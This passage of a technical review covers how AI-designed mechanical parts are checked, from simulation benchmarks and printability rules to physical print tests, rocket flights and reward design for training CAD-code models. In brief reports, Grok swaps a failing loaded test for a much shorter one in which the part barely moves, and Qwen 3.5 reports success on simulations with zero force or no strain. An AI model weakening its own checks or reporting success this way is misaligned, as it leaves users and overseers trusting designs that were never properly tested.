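| Driving force | No upper limit | The motor pushes a jammed mechanism through its jam |
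| Time step | Too long | Parts jump through each other, or springs shake harder and harder |
| Length of the test | One cycle only | Faults in the second cycle stay hidden |

Friction matters most for parts that must hold still. A block stays on a 10-degree ramp only if the friction coefficient is above 0.18, so a simulated brake on that slope would hold with the coefficient set to 0.3 but slide with it set to 0.1. The time step matters most for parts that move fast. A latch moving at half a metre per second travels 0.5 mm in a one-millisecond step but 5 mm in a ten-millisecond step, which is enough to pass through a 3 mm plate without the simulation registering contact.

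Simulating detailed contact can also be too slow. For one gearbox in FunCADBench, the set of mechanism design tasks by Zhang and colleagues, simulating six seconds of contact between the teeth would take about 90 minutes, but the benchmark allows only five minutes per test. Designers can therefore replace the tooth contact with a rule that transmits torque at the gear ratio. With this rule, a shorter test of a similar gearbox took a little over two minutes. The rule doesn't depend on the exact shape of the teeth, so the original geometry is checked separately for overlaps ten times per simulated second. A gear turning once per second rotates 36 degrees between checks, so a brief collision could go undetected.

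### FunCADBench

The benchmark, from October 2026, has 46 tasks that range from a hinged toolbox to a coin sorter. In BesiegeField, an earlier project, models assemble machines from ready-made blocks in a game simulator, but in this benchmark the model also designs the parts. Testing is difficult because each request leaves the design open. For example, one alarm clock may need winding, and another may need someone to lift a weight.

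Zhang and colleagues solve this with a fixed test template for each task. The template for a gripper, for example, requires the gripper to grasp an object, hold it under load, release it, and then repeat the sequence. An agent separate from the designer adapts the template to the particular gripper by choosing which part to push, where to apply the load and what to measure. A program then runs the simulation and compares the measurements with the limits.

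Claude Fable 5.1's first gripper picked up the object and would have passed a single-grasp test. But the object tipped over on release, and the second grasp closed on nothing, applying 0 N where the test required 10 N. The model widened the gripping pads and the object's rest, and lowered the maximum driving force from 50 to 35 N. The second grasp then reached 14.4 N, and the gripper passed all 16 checks.

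The designer may adjust some test conditions, as the change in driving force shows. In another task, a windscreen-wiper mechanism failed because its simulated drive kept reversing. The designer asked for gentler speed control and one more second of observation, and the same geometry passed. Those changes may be fair, but the result applies only to a wiper with that kind of drive.

Each model had one attempt of up to three hours per task. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 32 of the 46 mechanisms, GPT-6 Astra completed 22, Grok 4.6 completed 19 and Kimi K3 completed 14. Each completed eight or nine of the 11 simplest mechanisms. Of the 15 most complex, Fable completed five, Astra completed one and the others completed none.

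Zhang and colleagues also varied the support that two of the models received. The numbers are mechanisms completed out of 46:

| Support for the designer | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirements only | 1 | 3 |
| Requirements and a simulator | 8 | 10 |
| Full test system, with only "pass" or "fail" as feedback | 0 | 8 |
| Full test system with detailed feedback, but no images | 20 | 18 |
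| Full test system with detailed feedback and images | 22 | 19 |

Giving the models only a simulator helped much less than giving them the full system, because they chose their own tests and left gaps. Astra ran a clock's timekeeping mechanism for ten simulated minutes and tested its striker separately, but never tested the two together, so it missed that the hour wheel overlapped the alarm lever. When the loaded test of Grok's ratchet screwdriver failed for numerical reasons, Grok replaced it with a much shorter one in which the bit barely moved.

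The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, though. Designers with the full system could practise on the test templates used in the final evaluation. For designs from the first two rows, an evaluator had to turn them into a working simulation afterwards, and they counted as incomplete if this failed.

Detailed feedback identifies the failed requirement and gives the measured values. When designing a door latch, Grok received feedback that 13 of 15 checks had passed and that both failures concerned locking again after the door closed. It found that the latch was resting on the edge of the metal plate instead of entering the opening, reshaped the latch's tip, and passed all 15. When the only feedback on the same task was "fail", Grok changed the hinges, the handle bearings, the cam and the plate without identifying which of them mattered, and never completed the latch.

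Without detailed feedback, Astra scored zero, but in 43 of the 46 cases it stopped early and submitted partial results, typically with more than two hours left and often citing too little evidence to choose the next change. Grok continued until its time ran out in 36 cases. The benefit of detailed feedback therefore depends partly on whether a model keeps working without it.

Feedback from earlier attempts is also useful. Grok completed 36 mechanisms when it had up to eight attempts per task and could read the records of earlier ones. It completed 24 with eight attempts and no access to the records.

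Withholding images from the designer made little difference. The true difference may be smaller than the table suggests, because eight more runs of Grok with images completed only 15 to 18 mechanisms each. The models seldom looked at renders when they could, while simulation took up 75 to 85% of their tools' running time. The agents that prepared the tests could still see images, so these results don't show that images are useless for checking mechanisms.

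### Sound structures that don't work

FunCADBench gives each mechanism an overall pass or fail. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LMBuild*, score structure, appearance and function separately, which shows where designs fall short. They gave 30 systems the names and, where a system accepted images, pictures of 200 objects, including an office chair and a wheelchair. The language models had to build each object from parts and specify its joints, its materials and the order of assembly. Two of the strongest models scored as follows, out of 100:

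| Property | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts connected | 83.0 | 86.8 |
| No collisions | 95.9 | 95.7 |
| Stable | 86.7 | 84.0 |
| Resembles the reference | 74.9 | 68.2 |
| Has the parts it needs to function | 45.3 | 44.9 |
| Joints move correctly | 41.7 | 42.7 |
| Operates in simulation | 19.2 | 22.1 |

Claude Opus 5 has the highest simulation score in the results table, 22.1, although the paper's text gives the best scores as in the mid-30s. BrickGPT, a specialised system, scored nearly 100 for connected parts and the absence of collisions but only 33.5 for having the necessary parts, so a high score for structure is poor evidence that an object works.

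Some of the gap comes from the very short request. When Liu and colleagues added a description of the functions and the moving parts, such as drawers that slide out of a desk, the score for operating in simulation rose by 12 points. Extra rounds of revision improved scores by only about 2% overall, which Liu and colleagues attribute to models already being able to inspect their work during the first round. Another likely reason is that the feedback between rounds covers collisions, stability, faulty joints and missing parts, but not whether the object performed its function. The feedback in FunCADBench does cover this, and it improved results a great deal.

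### Solving the equations and choosing the right ones

The software may solve its equations inaccurately, or the equations may not match the real situation. Engineers use "verification" to mean checking the accuracy of the solution and "validation" to mean checking the model against reality.

Scripts can do most of the verification. They can repeat the analysis with smaller elements or shorter time steps to see whether the answer changes, check that the forces at the plate's fixed holes balance the 50 N load, and solve a problem with a known answer. Starostina and colleagues, for instance, compared their own solver's results for the flat plate with Tosca's on 15 meshes, and the stresses agreed to better than one part in ten million.

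A plate simulated with its load in the wrong direction can pass all of these tests. If the written request gives the direction, a script can compare it with the set-up and catch the mistake. But a script cannot determine from the files alone whether 50 N is the load the plate will carry when mounted on a wall.

Language models that write the set-up themselves sometimes solve the wrong problem without detecting the error. In another experiment, Starostina and colleagues asked six models, in plain words, to shape a bar so that it strains as little as possible when pulled. The models had to write the whole analysis. Five usually managed it, but Qwen 3.5 succeeded in only one of nine sessions. In three of its failures, the simulation ran and the model reported success, although the material could not deform permanently, which the task required it to be able to do, the pulling force was zero,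 or there was no strain at all. For the stent, people therefore wrote and checked the set-up, and the model could change only the shape.

Validation needs measurements of a real part, or at least a model that is closer to reality. The stent simulation left out damage to the metal and crimping, the step that squeezes the stent onto its balloon before it goes into the body. The researchers took one of GPT-6 Astra's earlier designs, which had scored 25% better than the original, and ran it through a fuller model with both effects and a different magnesium alloy. This took 39 hours. The strain was still lower than in the original, but only by 14%, and damage at the worst spot was 63% lower. However, the new stent needed about 16% more force to crimp, and neighbouring crowns touched when it was fully crimped. A finer mesh in the simpler simulation could not have revealed either problem, because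 that simulation did not include crimping.

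## Checking printability and printing the part

The stress estimate for the example plate assumed a solid piece of plastic, exactly 6 mm thick and equally strong in every direction. An FDM print rarely meets any of these assumptions, and software can predict only some of the differences before printing. To find the rest, someone has to print the plate, measure it, bolt it in place and load it.

The table lists the stages in their usual order, with rough times for a part the size of the plate.

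| Stage | What it first reveals | On the plate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric rules | Thin walls, steep overhangs, poor contact with the printer's bed, tight gaps | No problem lying flat; overhanging hole roofs on edge | Under a second |
| Slicing | Details too fine for the nozzle, need for supports, weight, print time | 30 layers, 23 g of PLA if solid | Seconds to minutes |
| Toolpath inspection | Plastic laid over empty air, unstable columns, weak contact between layers | A tall, narrow column if it stands on its short edge | Seconds to minutes |
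| Printing | Lifted corners, cracks, loose strands | Corners that curl off the bed | Under an hour to several hours |
| Measurement | Shrinkage and undersized holes | Holes of perhaps 4.8 mm | Minutes |
| Fit test | Whether the real mating parts go together | Bolts that bind | Minutes |
| Load test | Real stiffness, weakness between layers | Sag, or a crack at a hole | Minutes to hours |

### Geometric rules

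Printability rules compare a measurement of the part with a limit set by the printing process. The limit for wall thickness depends on the width of the nozzle. A typical nozzle is 0.4 mm wide and lays a line of about that width, so a 1 mm wall has room for two lines. A slicer may leave out a wall thinner than one line. Singh and colleagues, whose wall and hole limits appeared earlier, apply each rule only to parts that have the relevant feature.

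The usual limit for overhangs is 45 degrees from vertical. If the layers are 0.2 mm high, a wall leaning at 45 degrees moves outwards by 0.2 mm per layer, and half of each 0.4 mm wide line rests on the line below. At 60 degrees the wall moves out by 0.35 mm per layer, so almost the whole line hangs in the air and tends to droop.

Bed contact and overhangs both depend on which way up the part is. Du, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Task-Driven 3D Printability Assistance via Geometry- and Knowledge-Grounded LLM Reasoning*, combine them with two measures of height in one score, which their software computes for six orientations:

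```
score = 0.58 × (overhang area / total surface area)
      + 0.16 × min(1, slenderness / 10)
      + 0.12 × (1 − bed contact area / footprint area)
      + 0.14 × (height / longest dimension)
```

Slenderness is the height divided by the shorter horizontal side, and the software selects the orientation with the lowest score. The plate scores about 0.02 lying flat, 0.18 on its long edge and 0.31 on its short edge. These scores exclude the face resting on the bed from the overhang area, but the paper's definition includes all downward-facing, nearly horizontal surfaces. If the software applied that definition as written, the plate would score 0.24 lying flat and 0.22 on its long edge, so the software would select the worse orientation.

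A clearance rule sets the gap between parts that have to fit together. A sample report from Du and colleagues' system includes a suggested gap of 0.1 to 0.2 mm for a snug fit between rigid parts, along with advice to print a small test piece first.

### Redesigning a part to satisfy the rules

A slicer can flag a steep overhang and add temporary supports, but it doesn't change the part. *AgentsCAD* (George, Keefe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can change the part itself. The system reads a STEP file, finds overhangs with a fixed rule, and gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 a description of every face and its neighbours. The model considers four remedies in a set order: turn the whole part, reshape individual features, add supports, or split the part in two. Software then makes the changes, and GPT-4o inspects renders of the result.

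The paper's example is a birdhouse with two horizontal round holes. Turning the birdhouse on its side made one hole vertical, which removed its overhang. (A separate component of the system overrode the model's choice of which face to lay on the bed.) The other hole stayed horizontal, so the system made it a teardrop, in which two 45-degree slopes meet at a point and replace the flat part at the top of the hole. The same change would work for the plate's holes if the plate had to be printed on edge. The point of each teardrop would reach about 1 mm above the original 5 mm circle, and the bolt would still sit in the round part below.

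After the change, the overhang rule flagged no further problems, the solid passed the kernel's check, and the volume had fallen by 0.75%. GPT-4o couldn't judge the wall thickness from the renders. George and colleagues mention a second test part without describing its results. A caption refers to validation by 3D printing, but they report no prints. The birdhouse therefore shows that the system can satisfy its own overhang rule, but not that the part prints well.

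Their most useful finding may be that giving the model tools to compute rotations eliminated its errors about rotation and overhangs in all their tests. Without the tools, the model's output proposed turning one face by +45 degrees when the correct angle was −30, and wrongly described the result as free of overhangs.

### Slicing and inspecting the toolpath

Slicing gives a better estimate of a part's weight than the solid model does, because it accounts for the infill (the pattern that partly fills the interior). *RocketSmith* (Pak, Barkley and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system for designing amateur rockets that sliced each part to estimate its weight, then recalculated the rocket's centre of gravity, which helps determine whether it flies straight. The builders later replaced these estimates with the weights of the printed parts.

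A slicer will write instructions for many parts that can't be printed. *Programming Manufacturing Robots with Imperfect AI* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes a program that examines the planned layers to catch such parts. It rejects a print if the slicer warns of poor bed adhesion, collapsing overhangs or long unsupported bridges. It also looks for islands, which are regions that start with nothing underneath, and for towers too tall for their width. It lowers the score without rejecting the print for lesser risks, such as weak bonding between layers, a first layer squashed too wide, and strands of plastic trailing across gaps.

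Samani and Atkeson ran this program on 100 simple parts from an online collection. With default settings and the original orientation, it flagged 6% as likely to fail. Turning each part to reduce its overhangs raised the share flagged to 9%, presumably because some parts then stood less securely. When ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking or Gemini 3 Pro was asked to choose the orientation and settings directly, the program flagged 15% of the parts for each model.

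A search tried 56 configurations per part, with GPT-5.2 suggesting changes, and none of the configurations it selected were flagged. This was almost guaranteed, because the search treated any flagged configuration as infinitely bad, and the program that did the flagging also graded the results. An unguided search also ended with none flagged. The guided search found the best-scoring configuration for 78% of the parts, compared with 7% for the unguided search. This is better evidence that GPT-5.2's suggestions helped, though it also relies on the program's own scores.

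The physical evidence is photographs of a few prints from one Prusa printer, which Samani and Atkeson compared by eye. One part's overhang curled upwards with the default and ChatGPT settings, but the guided search added a support that prevented this. On another part, the configuration from the unguided search left loose strands between two posts, even though it had passed every rejection test.

### What printing exposes on the example plate

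Small printed holes often come out too narrow. *Quality Evaluation of Small Features Fabricated by Fused Filament Fabrication Method* examined ABS holes of 2 to 5 mm under a microscope and found them smaller than designed and not fully round, with the smallest holes affected most. In *Rheological, Viscoelastic, and Dynamic Mechanical Behavior of ZnO-Filled and MA-Modified PP/SEBS Filaments*, caliper readings on a polypropylene blend piece showed that six hexagonal openings about 7 to 8 mm across were 0.15 to 0.22 mm too small, while a 57 mm dimension on the same piece was only 0.04 mm short. The plate could easily be almost exactly the right length and still have holes too tight for its bolts.

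Larger holes in PLA may not have this problem. *Overview and Comparison of PLA Filaments Commercially Available in Europe* found that holes of about 15 mm were within 0.06 mm of their design size, with some slightly too large. However, *Multi-Objective Optimization of FDM Dimensional Accuracy for PLA/TPU Blends* reports that every length, width, inner diameter and outer diameter was smaller than designed, in both plain PLA and the blends, and attributes this to shrinkage on cooling.

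An error of 0.1 to 0.2 mm is a reasonable guess for the plate's 5 mm holes until someone measures them, preferably in two directions because they may not be round. An error that size is enough to keep an M5 bolt from fitting, and changing one number in the program, the hole diameter, fixes it. Workshops commonly use a 5.5 mm hole for an M5 bolt, which leaves room for the printer's error.

**Warping.** Each new layer shrinks as it cools and pulls on the layers beneath it, which can lift the corners of a wide, flat part off the bed. ABS is particularly prone to this. *Enhancing Effect of Coupling Agent Sizing on the Mechanical Properties*, which compared carbon-fibre-filled ABS with plain ABS, attributes warping, cracking and weak bonds between layers to ABS's high shrinkage. Pak and colleagues found cracks in their ABS rocket bodies and filled them with epoxy.

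If the plate's corners lift by half a millimetre, measuring its length with a caliper will show almost no change. Setting the plate on a flat surface will reveal the fault, because it will rock. Tightening the bolts may pull it flat against the wall, but this puts the plate under stress before it carries any load.

**Weakness between layers.** The plate's bending load stretches the material along its 80 mm length. If the plate prints lying flat, that stretching runs along the layers. If it prints standing on its short edge, the load pulls the layers apart. (Standing it on its long edge avoids this, because the layers then run along the length again.)

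In the carbon-fibre study, plain ABS broke at about 24 MPa when pulled across the layers. The earlier estimate for the plate put the peak stress at around 30 MPa, at the rims of the fixed holes, so an ABS plate printed on its short edge could well crack there under 50 N. Its strength might be below 24 MPa, because the researchers found tall, thin test pieces too unstable to print and instead cut them from a larger upright plate with a water jet.

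PLA has the same kind of weakness. *A Comparative Study for Material Selection in 3D Printing* found that the strength and stiffness of PLA and PETG, another common printing plastic, depended strongly on print direction but little on layer thickness. In *Surface Integrity and Mechanical Performance of Vertically Printed FDM-PLA After Laser Polishing*, PLA pieces printed upright broke suddenly, with hardly any permanent stretching beforehand to warn that a plate was about to fail.

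The tester bolts one pair of the plate's holes to a block, hangs 5.1 kg (50 N) from the other pair, and measures the sag. The earlier formula gave 2 mm, using a typical stiffness for PLA. *Mechanical Properties of Additively Manufactured Polymeric Materials* measured an average stiffness of about 2,350 MPa on printed PLA, which raises the prediction to 2.6 mm. A much larger sag suggests too little infill or poor bonding. If the plate holds, the test shows only that its strength is above 50 N, and the tester has to load a copy until it breaks to find out how far above.

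### An assistant tested on 75 prints

Du and colleagues tested whether software could choose the material, orientation and settings for a part from its mesh and a plain description of its use. They paired each of four test shapes with two uses. One shape, for example, was to be either a desk ornament or an object left in a hot car. They ran each pairing three times with each of four methods, for 24 trials per method. The methods that needed a language model used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

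Of the 96 recommendations, 21 lacked essential information, such as the orientation, and counted as failures without a print. The other 75 were all printed on the same model of printer, the Bambu Lab X1 Carbon. Parts that printed without a major fault then had to pass a test suited to their use, with a pass mark fixed in advance. A bridge-shaped part for a car dashboard carried a 300 g weight for 30 minutes at 85°C and had to keep its shape to within 2% of its span. A plug-in part went through 20 insertions and removals and then had to hold its mating part under a 500 g load.

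| Method | Printed without a major fault | Also passed the test for its use |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric rules alone | 12 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| Language model alone | 9 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Language model with a database of materials | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Full assistant, with geometry and materials | 18 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

The paper's abstract describes the assistant's 75% print rate as covering 96 trials, but it covers only the assistant's 24 trials. The zero in the third row comes largely from incomplete recommendations, so it is weak evidence of how well a language model with good knowledge of materials would do if it filled in every setting.

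Du and colleagues then gave the assistant a record of how its six failed prints had gone wrong and let it try again. All six parts printed properly and passed their tests, which raised the share of suitable parts from 66.7% (16 of 24) to 91.7% (22 of 24). The other two parts, which had printed well but failed their use tests, remained unsuitable.

The retest shows that the assistant can repair a known failure, but it included no new parts, so it doesn't show that first attempts improved. The six failures came from two combinations of shape and use, each repeated three times, so the evidence is closer to two independent repairs than six. The assistant's success rate in the 24 trials before the retest has a 95% interval of 47% to 82% if the trials are treated as independent, and the clustering of results by combination makes the true uncertainty wider. Three experts scored the assistant's written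 reports without knowing which method had produced them, but the paper doesn't describe blinding for the physical tests.

### Four rockets

Pak and colleagues put their rockets through a much harsher test by flying them. Their system, RocketSmith, runs in Claude Code and uses flight-simulation software to choose a rocket's dimensions. It then writes CAD programs for the parts with help from CADSmith, the system with two correction loops described earlier. Three of the researchers built four rockets between 80 and 115 cm long, with motors so powerful that buyers need a certificate, and flew them near Pittsburgh on 3 May 2026.

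A range safety officer inspected each rocket before launch, and the builders made the adjustments the officer asked for. All four flew straight. The researchers judged two of them fit to fly again afterwards:

| Rocket | Outcome | Altitude, measured and predicted |
|---|---|---|
| High Power 1 | Body split when the parachute opened late | 276 m and 339 m |
| High Power 2 | Parachute section failed to separate; hit the ground at high speed | No altimeter |
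| High Power 3 | Landed intact in a tree; body split during retrieval | No altimeter |
| High Power 4 | Recovered with minor marks | 479 m and 570 m |

Both altimeters recorded a little over 80% of the predicted height. Their peak acceleration readings were further off, at 56% and 70% of the prediction, although small altimeters may smooth out a brief peak.

Neither loss had much to do with the simulated ascent. On High Power 1, the charge that pushes out the parachute fired about 14 seconds after launch instead of 10. The rocket was falling fast by then, and the jolt broke its body. Pak and colleagues blame the adjustment of the motor's delay, which a person makes by drilling. High Power 2 was the only rocket held together by shear pins, small plastic screws that should snap when the charge fires. The pins may have held too well, though the paper doesn't establish the cause. High Power 3's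 builder used only friction to hold the nose cone in place, to reduce resistance when the charge fired.

People also prepared all the final print files by hand, to avoid failed prints before the launch date, and designed one rocket's motor retainer and the electronics covers without RocketSmith. High Power 4, which performed best, had the most human involvement. The flights are good evidence that AI-designed parts can survive demanding use, but much weaker evidence of how often they would without that help. Two successes in four flights are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

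### What a successful print leaves unknown

A plate that prints well, accepts its bolts and holds 50 N for an hour may still crack after a few thousand loadings (fatigue), or sag further month by month because plastic slowly stretches under a steady load. Du and colleagues' repeated-use tests stopped at 20 cycles, while a shelf that someone loads and unloads twice a day goes through 730 cycles in a year.

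A part that passes every test at room temperature can still fail when it gets hot. PLA is stiff and prints easily, but it softens in a hot car, so Du and colleagues heated the parts intended for use in cars to 85°C.

Two prints of the same design may also differ. In *The Impact of Elevated Printing Speeds and Filament Color*, natural PLA test pieces were 0.66% too narrow at a print speed of 100 mm/s and 2.43% too wide at 600 mm/s. Black PLA at 600 mm/s was only 0.68% too wide. Under the 1% dimensional tolerance that Chen and colleagues use, the black piece would pass, but the natural one printed at the same speed would fail. Samani and Atkeson, citing a systematic review, report that supposedly optimal print settings often don't carry over to other printers or objects.

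Repeating the print helps with variation between copies, but slowly. If a fraction p of prints fail, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p) to the power n. The highest failure rate still compatible with n successes, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

```
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

| Prints without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
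| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ten good plates in a row are therefore consistent with a process that ruins one plate in four. The calculation is also valid only if the prints are independent and future prints are made under the same conditions. Ten copies printed from one spool on one afternoon are a poor sample of next year's production, and they provide no evidence about the next part the model designs. Someone would have to print ten different designs, chosen at random from the work the model will do, to put an upper limit on the model's own failure rate.

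### When a print is worth its cost

A solid plate uses about 50 cents' worth of plastic at $20 per kilogram. A printer that lays down 8 mm³ per second needs about 40 minutes to print it, plus time for heating and for moving between lines. Labour usually costs more than the plastic, since someone has to remove the plate, measure it, bolt it in place and apply a load.

Larger parts take far longer to print. *Prompt-to-Parts* (Noever, 2025) puts printing four hand tools at more than 7 hours and 155 g of filament, compared with 14 minutes to assemble rough equivalents from toy bricks. One of Pak and colleagues' rocket bodies took four days to print.

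Digital checks are usually much faster than printing. Du and colleagues' assistant takes 46 seconds per part, nearly all of it spent running the language model, while the geometry calculations take 0.003 seconds. But each run of the stent simulation took about two hours, longer than printing the plate. Software's greater advantage is that it can check hundreds of candidates at once with nobody present.

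A simple rule for a part that has passed the digital checks is to print it when

```
chance of a hidden fault × cost of that fault in use  >  cost of the test
```

If printing and testing the plate costs $10, mostly in labour, and a failure in use would cost $200, the test pays for itself when the chance of a fault it would catch is above 5%. The chance is easily that high for a bolt in a tight hole, but it is close to zero for the plate's overall length, so printing the plate only to check its length would be a waste.

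*Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) proposes much the same policy for expensive measurements in automated laboratories, which is to accept a prediction only when its calibrated uncertainty is low and otherwise to measure. Uncertainty is calibrated when the stated error margins match the errors that actually occur. A language model's statement of confidence alone doesn't meet that condition.

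Printing part of the design is often enough. A 16 mm square corner of the plate contains a complete hole and uses under 8% of the plastic. Printing it takes a few minutes and shows whether the bolt fits, though it can't show whether the full plate would warp.

### Laboratories that print and test by themselves

Robots can do this work for some kinds of part. *A Bayesian experimental autonomous researcher for mechanical design* introduces a laboratory that chooses a design, prints it, tests it and uses the result to choose the next one. It argues that physical tests are necessary because random defects often determine when a real sample fails, and because structures that crumple and press against themselves are hard to simulate. *Using simulation to accelerate autonomous experimentation* likewise treats finite element analysis as able to speed up such experiments but not to replace them.

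*Superlative mechanical energy absorbing efficiency discovered through self-driving lab-human partnership* describes a version with five printers in an arc around a robot arm. The arm can also reach a scale and a testing machine, which crushes each part and records how much energy it absorbs. *Foams with 3D Spatially Programmed Mechanics Enabled by Autonomous Active Learning* reused the system with a different printer to study printed foams, and had it choose the samples its statistical model was least certain about.

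Crushing tests are easy to automate because the robot only has to set the part down between two flat plates. Testing the example plate would require bolts, a block to hold it and a way to hang the load, and the next bracket would probably need a different setup. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the general limitation of automated laboratories, which can run only the procedures they were built for. The paper's system, from October 2026, designs its own laboratory layout, robot skills and workflow for a given goal. Its end-to-end physical demonstration was the synthesis of quantum dots (tiny semiconductor crystals), so it has not been tested on bolting up and loading an unfamiliar bracket.

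## Training a model on the results of the checks

In most of the systems described so far, a failed check leads to another attempt at the same part, and the model doesn't change. Reinforcement learning uses the results of the checks to adjust the model, so that its later parts are more likely to pass. This takes many checks. *CAD-Coder* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used about 150,000 descriptions of parts and generated eight programs for each, for a total of about 1.2 million programs to run and score. If each check took two hours, like the stent simulation, one machine would need about 270 years. Most training therefore relies on the fastest checks, which are running the program and comparing the result with a reference shape.

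### How a check becomes a reward

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example programs piece by piece. This teaches it the CAD language, but it also penalizes a correct program that happens to be written differently from the example. Reinforcement learning comes second and scores only what the program builds. The systems in this section all use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. One round has five steps:

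1. The model writes several programs for the same request, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A script runs each program.
3. The script compares each part with the reference shape and converts the result into a number, the reward. A program that crashes gets a fixed low reward.
4. The script compares each reward with the average of the group.
5. The training software adjusts the model so that above-average programs become more likely and below-average ones less likely.

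The result of the fourth step is called the advantage. For program i in a group of k programs with rewards r₁ to r_k, it is

```
A_i = ( r_i − mean(r_1, ..., r_k) ) / std(r_1, ..., r_k)
```

where std is the standard deviation. Older methods train a second network to predict the reward a model should expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves computing time.

In the fifth step, the software adjusts the model to increase

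```
mean over programs i and tokens t of  min( ρ A_i, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) A_i )  −  β × KL
```

A token is a short piece of text, and ρ is its new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the program. The clip limits the gain from changing that probability in a single round. KL measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

Every token in a program gets the same advantage, so the update can't single out a faulty line in an otherwise good program. If all the programs in a group score the same, for example because they all crash, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Guan and colleagues had a similar problem when they used Chamfer distance (the average gap between two surfaces) as the only reward. After about 200 steps the model began to write invalid code, which left no shapes to measure,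 and training stopped.

### Three reward rules

In their full method, Guan and colleagues convert the Chamfer distance (CD) into a reward in stages:

```
reward = 1                                    if CD < 0.00001
         falling in a straight line to 0.01   as CD rises to 0.5
         0                                    if CD > 0.5 or the program fails
```

They add a second reward for the right format, which is a block of reasoning and a block of Python code.

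A simpler rule comes from cadrille, a model that rebuilds CAD programs from images, point clouds or text. Kabisov and colleagues credit it as the first to apply this kind of training to the task. Elistratov, Barannikov and colleagues (2026), in *CADEvolve*, took over the rule unchanged. It depends on IoU, the measure of shared volume:

```
reward = 10 × IoU   if the code compiles
         −10        otherwise
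```

For *BenchCAD*, Zhang and colleagues trained a model with a reward that also depends on how the program builds the part:

```
reward = 0.2 × operation recall + 0.8 × IoU
         −1   if the program can't be parsed
```

Operation recall is the benchmark's score for using a part's essential operations.

The example plate shows how differently these rules treat missing holes:

| Rule | Correct plate | Plate without holes | Failed program |
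|---|---|---|---|
| CAD-Coder, geometry only | 1 | 0.99997 | 0 |
| cadrille and CADEvolve | 10 | 9.75 | −10 |
| BenchCAD | 1 | 0.78 | −1 |

The first row assumes exact surfaces and a plate scaled to a length of 1. The holes barely change the reward under CAD-Coder's rule because the reward falls linearly over a very wide range of distances. Even a shape whose surfaces were typically 13 mm from the plate's would earn 0.90. The last row assumes that drilling is the plate's only essential operation. Its rule separates the two plates best, but it gives the extra 0.2 for the drilling command, so a program that drills in the wrong place still earns it.

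### One group of four plates

Suppose the model writes four programs for the plate. One is correct, one leaves out the holes, one crashes, and one builds a poor shape with an IoU of 0.6. The average reward under the cadrille rule is 3.94.

| Program | Reward | Reward minus average | Divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct plate | 10 | 6.06 | 0.74 |
| No holes | 9.75 | 5.82 | 0.71 |
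| Crash | −10 | −13.94 | −1.70 |
| Poor shape | 6 | 2.06 | 0.25 |

Cadrille and CADEvolve use a variant called Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division, so the third column gives their advantages.

The update discourages crashing far more strongly than it encourages any other result. It also encourages the plate without holes, 96% as strongly as the correct plate. It even encourages the poor shape, because the crash lowers the average. If a crash scored 0 instead of −10, the average would be 6.44 and the poor shape's advantage would be −0.44.

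Elistratov and colleagues combine this with CPPO, which saves time by training the model only on the programs with the largest advantages, positive or negative. If CPPO kept two of these four programs, it would keep the one that crashed and the one that made the correct plate, and the one that made the plate without holes would have no effect on the model.

Once crashes are rare, training depends more on small differences in reward. In a group with one correct plate and three that lack holes, the advantages without the division are 0.18 and −0.06. The signs are now right, but the push towards the correct plate is only about a thirtieth as strong as in the first group. With the division, the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58, however small the gap between the rewards. The division helps the model learn small features, but it also amplifies meaningless differences, such as the random error in a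 sampled Chamfer distance. Neither version helps if none of the four programs drills the holes.

### Fewer failures and closer shapes

The table shows results before and after reinforcement learning on DeepCAD, a collection of mostly simple parts, and MCB, a collection of real mechanical components. The cadrille and CADEvolve figures come from Elistratov and colleagues. The CADENA figures come from Kabisov and colleagues, who averaged and aligned their results differently, so those rows aren't comparable with the others.

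| Model | Test set | IoU before | IoU after | Invalid before | Invalid after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cadrille | DeepCAD | 86.5% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| cadrille | MCB | 40.4% | 47.6% | 14.3% | 2.5% |
| CADEvolve | DeepCAD | 72.1% | 92.6% | 19.0% | 0.2% |
| CADEvolve | MCB | 42.0% | 51.4% | 32.0% | 2.3% |
| CADENA | DeepCAD | 91.7% | 96.1% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| CADENA | MCB | 75.2% | 88.2% | 12.0% | 0.7% |

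Invalid parts became rare in every case, as expected from the worked example. CADEvolve gained the most. Its supervised training included operations such as sweeps and lofts, which fail more often than the sketches and extrusions that cadrille learned from. On DeepCAD, CADEvolve was well behind cadrille before reinforcement learning and slightly ahead afterwards.

The choice of training parts also affects the results. When Elistratov and colleagues added MCB parts to the reinforcement learning, the IoU on other MCB parts rose from 51.4% to 55.2%. The IoU fell from 92.6% to 91.1% on DeepCAD and from 87.2% to 84.0% on Fusion 360, another collection of fairly simple parts.

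CAD-Coder works from text, and its results show which errors training removed. The distances are multiplied by 1,000.

| Training | Mean Chamfer distance | Median Chamfer distance | Invalid programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 74.55 | 0.33 | 5.33% |
| Reinforcement learning without the supervised stage | 76.20 | 0.95 | 5.33% |
| Both | 17.34 | 0.20 | 4.95% |
| Both, plus 1,500 examples of written-out reasoning | 6.54 | 0.17 | 1.45% |

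The mean is far above the median in every row, so a minority of badly wrong parts must account for most of the mean. Training made these parts rarer or less wrong, while the typical part, which was already close, improved much less in absolute terms. One would expect this from a reward that is nearly the same for a good part as for a perfect one. Reinforcement learning without the supervised stage did no better than supervised training alone. It also took 146 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 7 hours for the supervised stage.

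### CADENA's comparison of rewards

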